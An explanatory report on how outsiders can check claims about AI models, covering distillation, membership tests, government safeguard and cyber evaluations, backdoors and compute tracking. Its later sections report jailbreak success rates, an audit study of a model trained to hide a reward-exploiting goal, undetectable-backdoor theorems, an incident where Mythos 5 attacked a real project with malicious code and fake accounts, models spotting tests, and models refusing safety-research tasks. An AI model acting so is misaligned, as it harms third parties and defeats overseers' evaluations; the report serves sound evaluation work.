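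The company that runs the stronger model can see much more. Its logs may show a group of accounts sending similar requests around the clock, who paid for the accounts, and exactly which answers they received. This can be good evidence that somebody was harvesting answers on a large scale, but the company still has to show that the answers were used to train a particular model. Outsiders usually can't inspect the logs.

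On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Several of these companies publish their models' weights, but outsiders can't use those weights to check the accusation. They would need the American providers' records or evidence from inside the Chinese companies.

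According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The officials' defence of the technique neither confirms nor denies that a particular company used it.

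Sources in the Reuters account also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even complete logs would not be enough to settle this, because they would not show how good the Chinese models would have been without training on answers from American models.

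A provider could make its evidence easier to check by giving suspicious accounts a few harmless but distinctive answers and depositing a dated list of them with a third party. If a later model repeated those answers, and models from other developers did not, outsiders could verify the match without reading anyone's logs.

### Finding a text in the training data

A long, exact quotation is strong evidence about training data because a model that had never seen the passage would have to guess every word. Even if it had a 50% chance of guessing each word correctly, which is generous for most prose, its chance of getting 50 words in a row right would be about one in a million billion.

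Before relying on a match, the examiner has to check that the prompt did not contain the passage, that the model could not search the web, and that other writers do not often quote the passage. Even then, the match shows only that the text was in the training data, not where the developer got it. The developer may have bought the book, copied it from a pirate site or collected a web page that reproduced the chapter.

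Models never reproduce most of their training text word for word, so researchers have also tried to detect it statistically. A membership test typically measures how well a model predicts a text, on the theory that it will better predict text it was trained on. But some text is easy to predict even if the model was never trained on it. An unpublished manuscript full of clichés may score higher than an inventive novel that was in the training data. A large model may also be trained on a given page only once or twice among trillions of tokens, which barely changes its predictions.

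The false positive rate is also hard to establish. An examiner would need texts that were definitely left out of the training data but otherwise resemble the suspect ones, and outsiders seldom have any. Using articles published after the model's release doesn't solve this, because the test may only be distinguishing old articles from new ones. A membership score for a single document is therefore a poor basis for accusing a developer of training on it.

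*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training texts. Models tend to predict texts from late in their training better than earlier ones. Suppose a developer shuffled its texts at random before training, and somebody else's model predicts the late texts better than the early ones. The difficulty of the texts can't explain this, because the shuffle was random. The developer can therefore calculate an exact p-value for the hypothesis that the other model is independent of its own.

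The method works on a model that returns only text, but it needs so much text that the test is somewhat costly. It also requires knowing the order in which the original developer used its training data. A developer that did not want to publish the whole record could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party could repeat the test. The method helps developers show that somebody built on their model, but a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on a book would need that company's own records.

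## Can outside testing confirm claims about capabilities and safeguards?

Outsiders usually can't tell from a model's answers what its developer trained it on, but they can test what it does. Governments have begun testing models whose developers they would rather not rely on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has published evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. Most of these models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without asking permission.

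### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some of them private. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In tests of safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

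The announcement quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who went well beyond the test scores in concluding that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was also evaluating Chinese models because a presidential plan required it to, so a sceptic could suspect it of looking for unfavourable results. Its later findings make this less likely. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's new model cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

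CAISI's summaries still need checking against its tables. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. But in CAISI's published table, Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks in one security benchmark, while V3.1 solved 36.7%. Both models solved 40% of the tasks in another security benchmark.

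The language of the questions also affected the results. Kimi agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% when they asked in English. An examiner who tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, released in 2026, put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

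| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public mathematics problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public programming problems | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public security puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 46% | 63% | 79% |
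| PortBench | Private programming tasks | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA-Diamond, partly to check that its own copy of the model was running properly. But developers choose which scores to publish, and sometimes which version of a model to enter in a ranking. In 2025, for example, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking.

The gap on PortBench might mean that DeepSeek's model had seen the public programming problems, or very similar ones, during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also lagged on the public security puzzles. It may simply be weaker at long tasks than at exam questions. Private tasks help to rule out memorisation, but outsiders can't check the PortBench result as they can the science test, which anyone can repeat by downloading V4.

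To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The method assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, which is clearly not quite true here. V4 does better than Opus 4.6 on the mathematics but much worse on the security puzzles, and a single score can't show that difference.

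Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said its GLM-5.2 ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. This is good evidence against Z.ai's claim if PortBench is a fair test of coding. However, Z.ai had referred to "standard coding benchmarks", and the gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified.

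A developer can always dispute a low score by saying the examiner used the model badly. This objection is reasonable, since CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. To address the objection, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1

CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The estimates are compatible because CAISI's covers five fields, while the British one covers only cybersecurity.

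A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of a model released four months earlier. But the gap was large on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced only two months earlier, scored 57.2%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of tests. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of its choice on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

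The institutes also let K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That success refutes any claim that K3 can't carry out such an attack by itself, at least on a network with no defenders. If its true success rate is one in ten, a test of only five attempts would have a 59% chance of recording no success.

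By December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that Moonshot's next model equalled an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reportedly lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Outsiders can measure how well the released model attacks a network, but not how much better it would have been with the missing material, since presumably only Moonshot has a version trained on it.

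### Bare models and guarded services

Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no claim to check and instead measured what the model would do. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on software flaws. A developer could truthfully advertise the first result without mentioning the second.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters switched on, as customers get them. It tested GLM-5.2 without filters, as people would run it on their own computers. This is the right comparison for judging which model is easier to misuse, but a poor guide to which developer did better at training its model to refuse, because the filters may account for much of the blocking by the American systems. Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test, might also block more than the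 model does alone.

To test capabilities, the institutes want the filters on American models turned off, which requires the developers' help. UK AISI can disable the filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". An evaluation of a Chinese model can therefore be fully independent of its developer, while the American figures reported beside it depend on cooperation.

Because the weights of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, are public, several examiners were able to test it. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September 2026, and three other examiners' findings followed within about six weeks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)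 reported that Irregular, a security research firm, saw the model complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their finding about GLM-5.3 is easy to check because rivals, governments and Z.ai itself have the same weights. They also report that the same techniques never succeeded against Anthropic's guarded models. That result deserves more caution because Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and because zero observed successes don't prove that the techniques can't work.

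### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose an examiner sends a service 300 independent dangerous requests and it handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 safe results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses like the ones tested.

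For other numbers of tests, the limit is roughly three divided by that number. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, an examiner would need about three million tests without a failure. Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 is compatible with a success rate of up to 7% on similar tasks. If a model refused all 30 requests in a test, its failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but the repeats won't reveal a weakness that none of the 30 questions touches. An examiner also has to exclude trials in which the model never attempted the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, but two of the models frequently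 refused to work on such research, which left them no chance to sabotage it. If a third of 300 trials ended in refusal, the limit would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

The assumption that the test requests resemble real ones is harder to defend. Suppose a safeguard fails on one possible request in 10,000. Three hundred random tests would have only a 3% chance of including such a request. But people who want to misuse a model search for requests that work instead of choosing at random, and when one of them finds such a request, the others can copy it. The safeguard could then fail for nearly all hostile users, even though it still fails on only one possible request in 10,000.

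CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 as an agent is a mild example. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but less well than the closed American ones. The fixed list alone would have made it look safer than it was.

The failure rate in a test made up of hostile requests would greatly overstate how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer, because most customers never ask for anything dangerous.

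### Does inside access find more?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that more prompting can't solve these problems. A black-box auditor learns little about requests nobody tried, can't examine a system's parts separately, and may find a failure without learning its cause. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently, look at the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether an ability was dormant. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

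An experiment by Anthropic provides some evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. Language models are often trained using a second model, called a reward model, that grades their answers. The researchers taught their model about invented flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws and not to admit doing so. The model then wrote answers that reward models would supposedly score highly, even where this made the answers worse.

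Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not find it.

This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues but is weak evidence for it. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't separate their effects. The training data included documents describing the invented flaws, which gave an obvious advantage to any team that searched it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights without the data, and none of the four teams was in that position.

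Later work is less conclusive. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. When success depends so much on luck, one team's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated investigator different tools for examining 56 models with hidden behaviours. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only generated varied prompts.

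Casper and colleagues are probably right that black-box tests can't support a confident claim that a model is safe, but today's methods for examining weights may not be able to either. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but tested the model almost entirely by prompting. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The strongest argument for black-box testing is that a customer can start today, while a regulator may wait years for a company to hand over its weights. One authentic counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim, and inspecting the weights would not change that.

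### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer could go further and build in a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when an input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

Their first theorem concerns examiners who can only send inputs to a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe and much of internet security depends on. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For any classifier, a dishonest developer can make a second version that checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if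 it finds one. An examiner with a realistic amount of computing power has almost no chance of finding even a single input on which the two versions differ, because finding one would require forging a signature.

An examiner with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second theorem therefore deals with examiners who have full access, including the complete model and its training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, those using a technique called random Fourier features, and assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. The developer tampers only with the random numbers the technique uses, and the examiner can't efficiently distinguish them from untampered ones.

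Neither theorem shows that any company has done this. The second doesn't apply to today's language models, so it doesn't settle whether somebody could hide a backdoor equally well in one. But the first means nobody can promise in general that enough black-box testing will find every backdoor.

A user may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose a model should multiply its input by three, but a backdoor makes it answer 100 when the input is 7. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 5, and asks about 12 (7 + 5) and 5. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user never triggers the backdoor and doesn't need to know it exists.

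The method requires knowing what kind of pattern the correct answers follow. Multiplication has such a pattern, but nobody has found a comparable one for a request like "write a helpful reply to this letter". The result is therefore encouraging in theory but of little use yet to someone examining a chatbot.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognise emissions tests, but a language model may recognise a safety test without anyone programming it to. This is because its training data includes a lot of writing about how people test models, and it can detect when a situation looks artificial.

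UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test that went wrong. In July 2026, the institute was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

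In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, to see whether eight models would do something similar. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody other than that target and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
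|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
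| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might well attack when doing so is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring if that reasoning reflects how it would behave outside a test.

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, and they also attacked less. Because these differences occurred together, the experiment can't show whether the later models behaved better because Anthropic trained them better or because they recognised the test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5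 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A different suspicion, that its actions have no real effects, can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs. It was right, and it might be more careful with real people. But in July, Mythos 5 had also described the people it was attacking as simulated, and they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. That seems sensible, because a model is dangerous if it can wrongly convince itself that its victims are imaginary.

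Testers need to watch a model work, because asking it what it would do can give a much better impression than its conduct justifies. The researchers replayed the July attack with simulated responses and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

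This investigation depended on access that ordinary outsiders don't have. Anthropic worked closely with the institute, and the researchers could read the full reasoning of every model they tested. They also acknowledge that this evidence comes from the models themselves. A model could suspect it was being tested without writing that down, and a customer who sees only the final answer would have even less evidence.

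### When the model changes after the test

A finding about a hosted service may no longer hold once the provider changes the model. If changes continued at the pace Chauvin and colleagues observed and were spread evenly, about four in ten endpoints would change at least once within a year.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early example in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had merely changed its usual guess from yes to no would have shown the same drop. After the researchers added numbers that weren't prime, the drop between versions was from 84% to 51%. The service had clearly changed, though by less than the first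 figures suggested.

An update can make both favourable and unfavourable findings out of date. Even if a developer has fixed a failure by the time an examiner publishes it, the examiner can still show that the earlier claim was false when the developer made it. An update weakens a favourable finding more. If a provider changes its model after 300 safe answers, the examiner has to restart the count to make the same statement about the new version.

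## What can outsiders find out about the computing power behind a model?

A provider can replace a hosted model overnight, but a developer that needs 100,000 more chips has to buy them, ship them and put them in a building with enough electricity. These steps leave evidence outside the company. Governments have good reasons to look for this evidence. The United States uses export controls to try to limit China's computing power, and some researchers hope that countries will one day agree on a limit for everyone.

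### Checking DeepSeek's figures

Some developers publish enough numbers for an outsider to check them against one another. During training, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token of text. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. That makes six operations per weight per token, so

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

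Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The computation was therefore about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Each chip must then have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. The H800 has slower links than the H100 but does arithmetic just as fast. The *Methodology* of the research group Epoch AI gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so DeepSeek's chips ran at about 17% of their peak. That is believable, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and DeepSeek did part of the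 arithmetic in slower, more precise formats.

At full speed, the same training would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000, anyone could have shown that at least one of its numbers was wrong.

The check is much weaker at detecting understated computation. If DeepSeek had secretly used 30 trillion tokens, its chips would have averaged about 35% of their peak, which is also achievable. The published figures would have looked just as plausible while understating the computation by half. Examiners can count V3's weights because DeepSeek published them, but they must rely on the company's own figures for the tokens and chip-hours.

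An examiner can also mistakenly reject a true claim. Someone who put all 671 billion weights into the formula would conclude that the chips had run at more than three times their maximum speed, and might accuse DeepSeek of lying.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages of training, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company says in its report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek had first done ten trial runs, each a tenth the size of the final one, it would have used about twice as much computation in total, and the published figures would still be accurate.

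The $2 is also an assumed rental price for such chips. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek owned its chips or what it paid for them. The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run, but DeepSeek didn't claim that it was the cost of developing V3.

The arithmetic also can't show which chips DeepSeek used, because the banned H100 and the H800 have the same peak speed and the 17% would be the same for both. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* refers to reports that DeepSeek trained other models on Blackwell chips, a later Nvidia generation. To test those reports, an examiner would need evidence of how the chips reached DeepSeek.

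Most developers publish less than DeepSeek did. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan, another Chinese company, could have trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese-made processors, as it said it had. Those two numbers are not enough for the formula, because the model might use all its weights for each token or only a few per cent of them, and the processors might have run for a week or half a year.

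### Counting fans in Abilene

Where the developer publishes nothing, an examiner can look at its buildings. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and large data centres usually need cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then counts the cooling units and their fans. By comparing hundreds of commercial cooling products, it has worked out roughly how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The power available to the computers is then

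IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the site implies about 212 MW. The two figures are close, but Epoch AI says it has adjusted its model to fit such reference cases, so they are no longer a fully independent test.

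OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI compared six figures for the power of each building, including cooling, some from company reports and others from its own calculations. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. About 103 MW of that goes to the computers, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW for the computers across the whole site. If each building holds 50,000 Nvidia chips, as Epoch AI assumes for the first one, each chip gets about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI estimates that the site can compute about as fast as a million H100 chips.

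The images also help date the construction. In September 2025 the first building looked finished, with cars parked neatly outside, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. A year later an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 MW, an average of 103 MW each.

Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already published the 103 MW figure, so Oracle's statement mainly shows that the two business partners use the same number. The outsiders' own evidence is the count of chillers, which supports the figure only roughly. For the last two buildings, Oracle gave no date and the latest high-resolution image was from July. Epoch AI assumed that they would take as long to finish as an earlier building had, and so counted them as operating from 1 November 2026, which means that a quarter of the 824 MW is a forecast.

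Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Larger errors happen when the examiner misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its model for estimating power doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

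Other researchers can check Epoch AI's calculation more easily than its interpretation of satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but doesn't publish it.

### Which chips are inside?

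Huawei runs a large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks it mainly through satellite images. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the picture. Epoch AI took these streaks, along with cars parked out front, as signs that a building was running. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw water vapour above the cooling towers of one building but not another, which still had a crane over it.

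By August the Horinger site had an estimated 170 MW for its computers, about a fifth of Abilene's power. But Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about a twelfth of Abilene's, because it believes the site uses Huawei's less efficient Ascend processors. A megawatt in Abilene provides about 2.6 times as much computation as one in Horinger.

Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner is thought to have bought by the date in question, which is sensible for a company that buys openly. But if a Chinese data centre were filled with smuggled Nvidia chips, the same method could estimate its electrical power correctly and still underestimate its computing capacity by more than half.

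Epoch AI also estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of its listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. A country's total in such a database is therefore much closer to a minimum than a full count.

### Why a building doesn't reveal its model

Abilene's chips could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days, so a claim of ten times that much training there in three months would be false. An examiner can infer only this kind of upper limit on a training run from the size of a building.

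Epoch AI points out that companies use the same data centres to experiment on models, train them and answer customers' requests. Several customers may rent parts of one site, and a developer may spread its work over several sites. Rental agreements are often secret. OpenAI is known to be the customer at Abilene, but the images don't show which of its models the chips are working on, or whether they are training anything.

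A smaller project could easily go unnoticed at a site of this size. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3 had about 0.2% of Abilene's present capacity. They would have needed only around 3 MW, so they would also have fitted in an ordinary data centre that nobody had a reason to photograph.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using its computing power without information about providers' customers, and calls for rules requiring providers to identify them. These rules would fill a gap, but outsiders would still depend on what the providers chose to record.

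### Following smuggled chips

Trade evidence can show who bought the chips and which model they were, which satellites can't. Conflict Armament Research traces missile parts by asking each holder who had the part next, but a smuggler has good reason not to answer. Prosecutors can demand records and question people under oath, so their cases are some of the best public evidence about diverted AI chips, though an indictment is only an accusation until a court has tested it.

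In June 2026 a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked Nvidia whether its recent public statements about diversion to China were accurate. It cited several Justice Department cases alleging such smuggling, with Malaysia among the countries on the route. The largest sum in recent reports is $2.5 billion, the value of the American servers and AI technology that prosecutors in March 2026 accused three people of illegally moving to China, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's summary of American coverage, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

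Journalists have found other routes. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report that a market vendor in Shenzhen was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million, and a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The second deal comes to about $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek reported using for V3. The conversion is very rough because the servers contain other expensive parts and the prices may have differed, but it shows that a single scheme could supply a serious developer.

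Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. Prosecutors and reporters discover only some of the schemes, so adding up their cases gives at best a minimum. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but says the exact volume is unknown. The 2 million or more dies that TSMC made for Sophgo are a separate matter, because they went into Huawei's own processors.

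Customs records could reveal that a country imports far more chips than its known data centres need. But those records show only what someone declared, and the goods may cross several borders under different companies' names. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export rules, has very few resources for tracing such shipments.

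American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can provide very good evidence about one shipment, but only if investigators suspected that shipment beforehand, and only until someone finds the device or unpacks the servers.

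Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* relays a report that Nvidia shortened its list of approved customers, sent inspectors and telephoned businesses to check that they were genuine. These checks might have exposed a company that had an office but no data centre, but they would be less useful against a genuine company that resold its chips after the visit.

### Asking a chip where it is

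A chip could also help to show where it is. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a coded answer that only it can produce, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that fast can't be in mainland China.

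A slow reply shows much less than a fast one, because the network may be congested. If a chip doesn't reply, it may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or its owner may have switched it off. The check therefore lets an honest owner prove that a chip is where it should be, provided nobody has copied the secret the chip uses to answer, but it can't prove that a chip that doesn't reply is in China.

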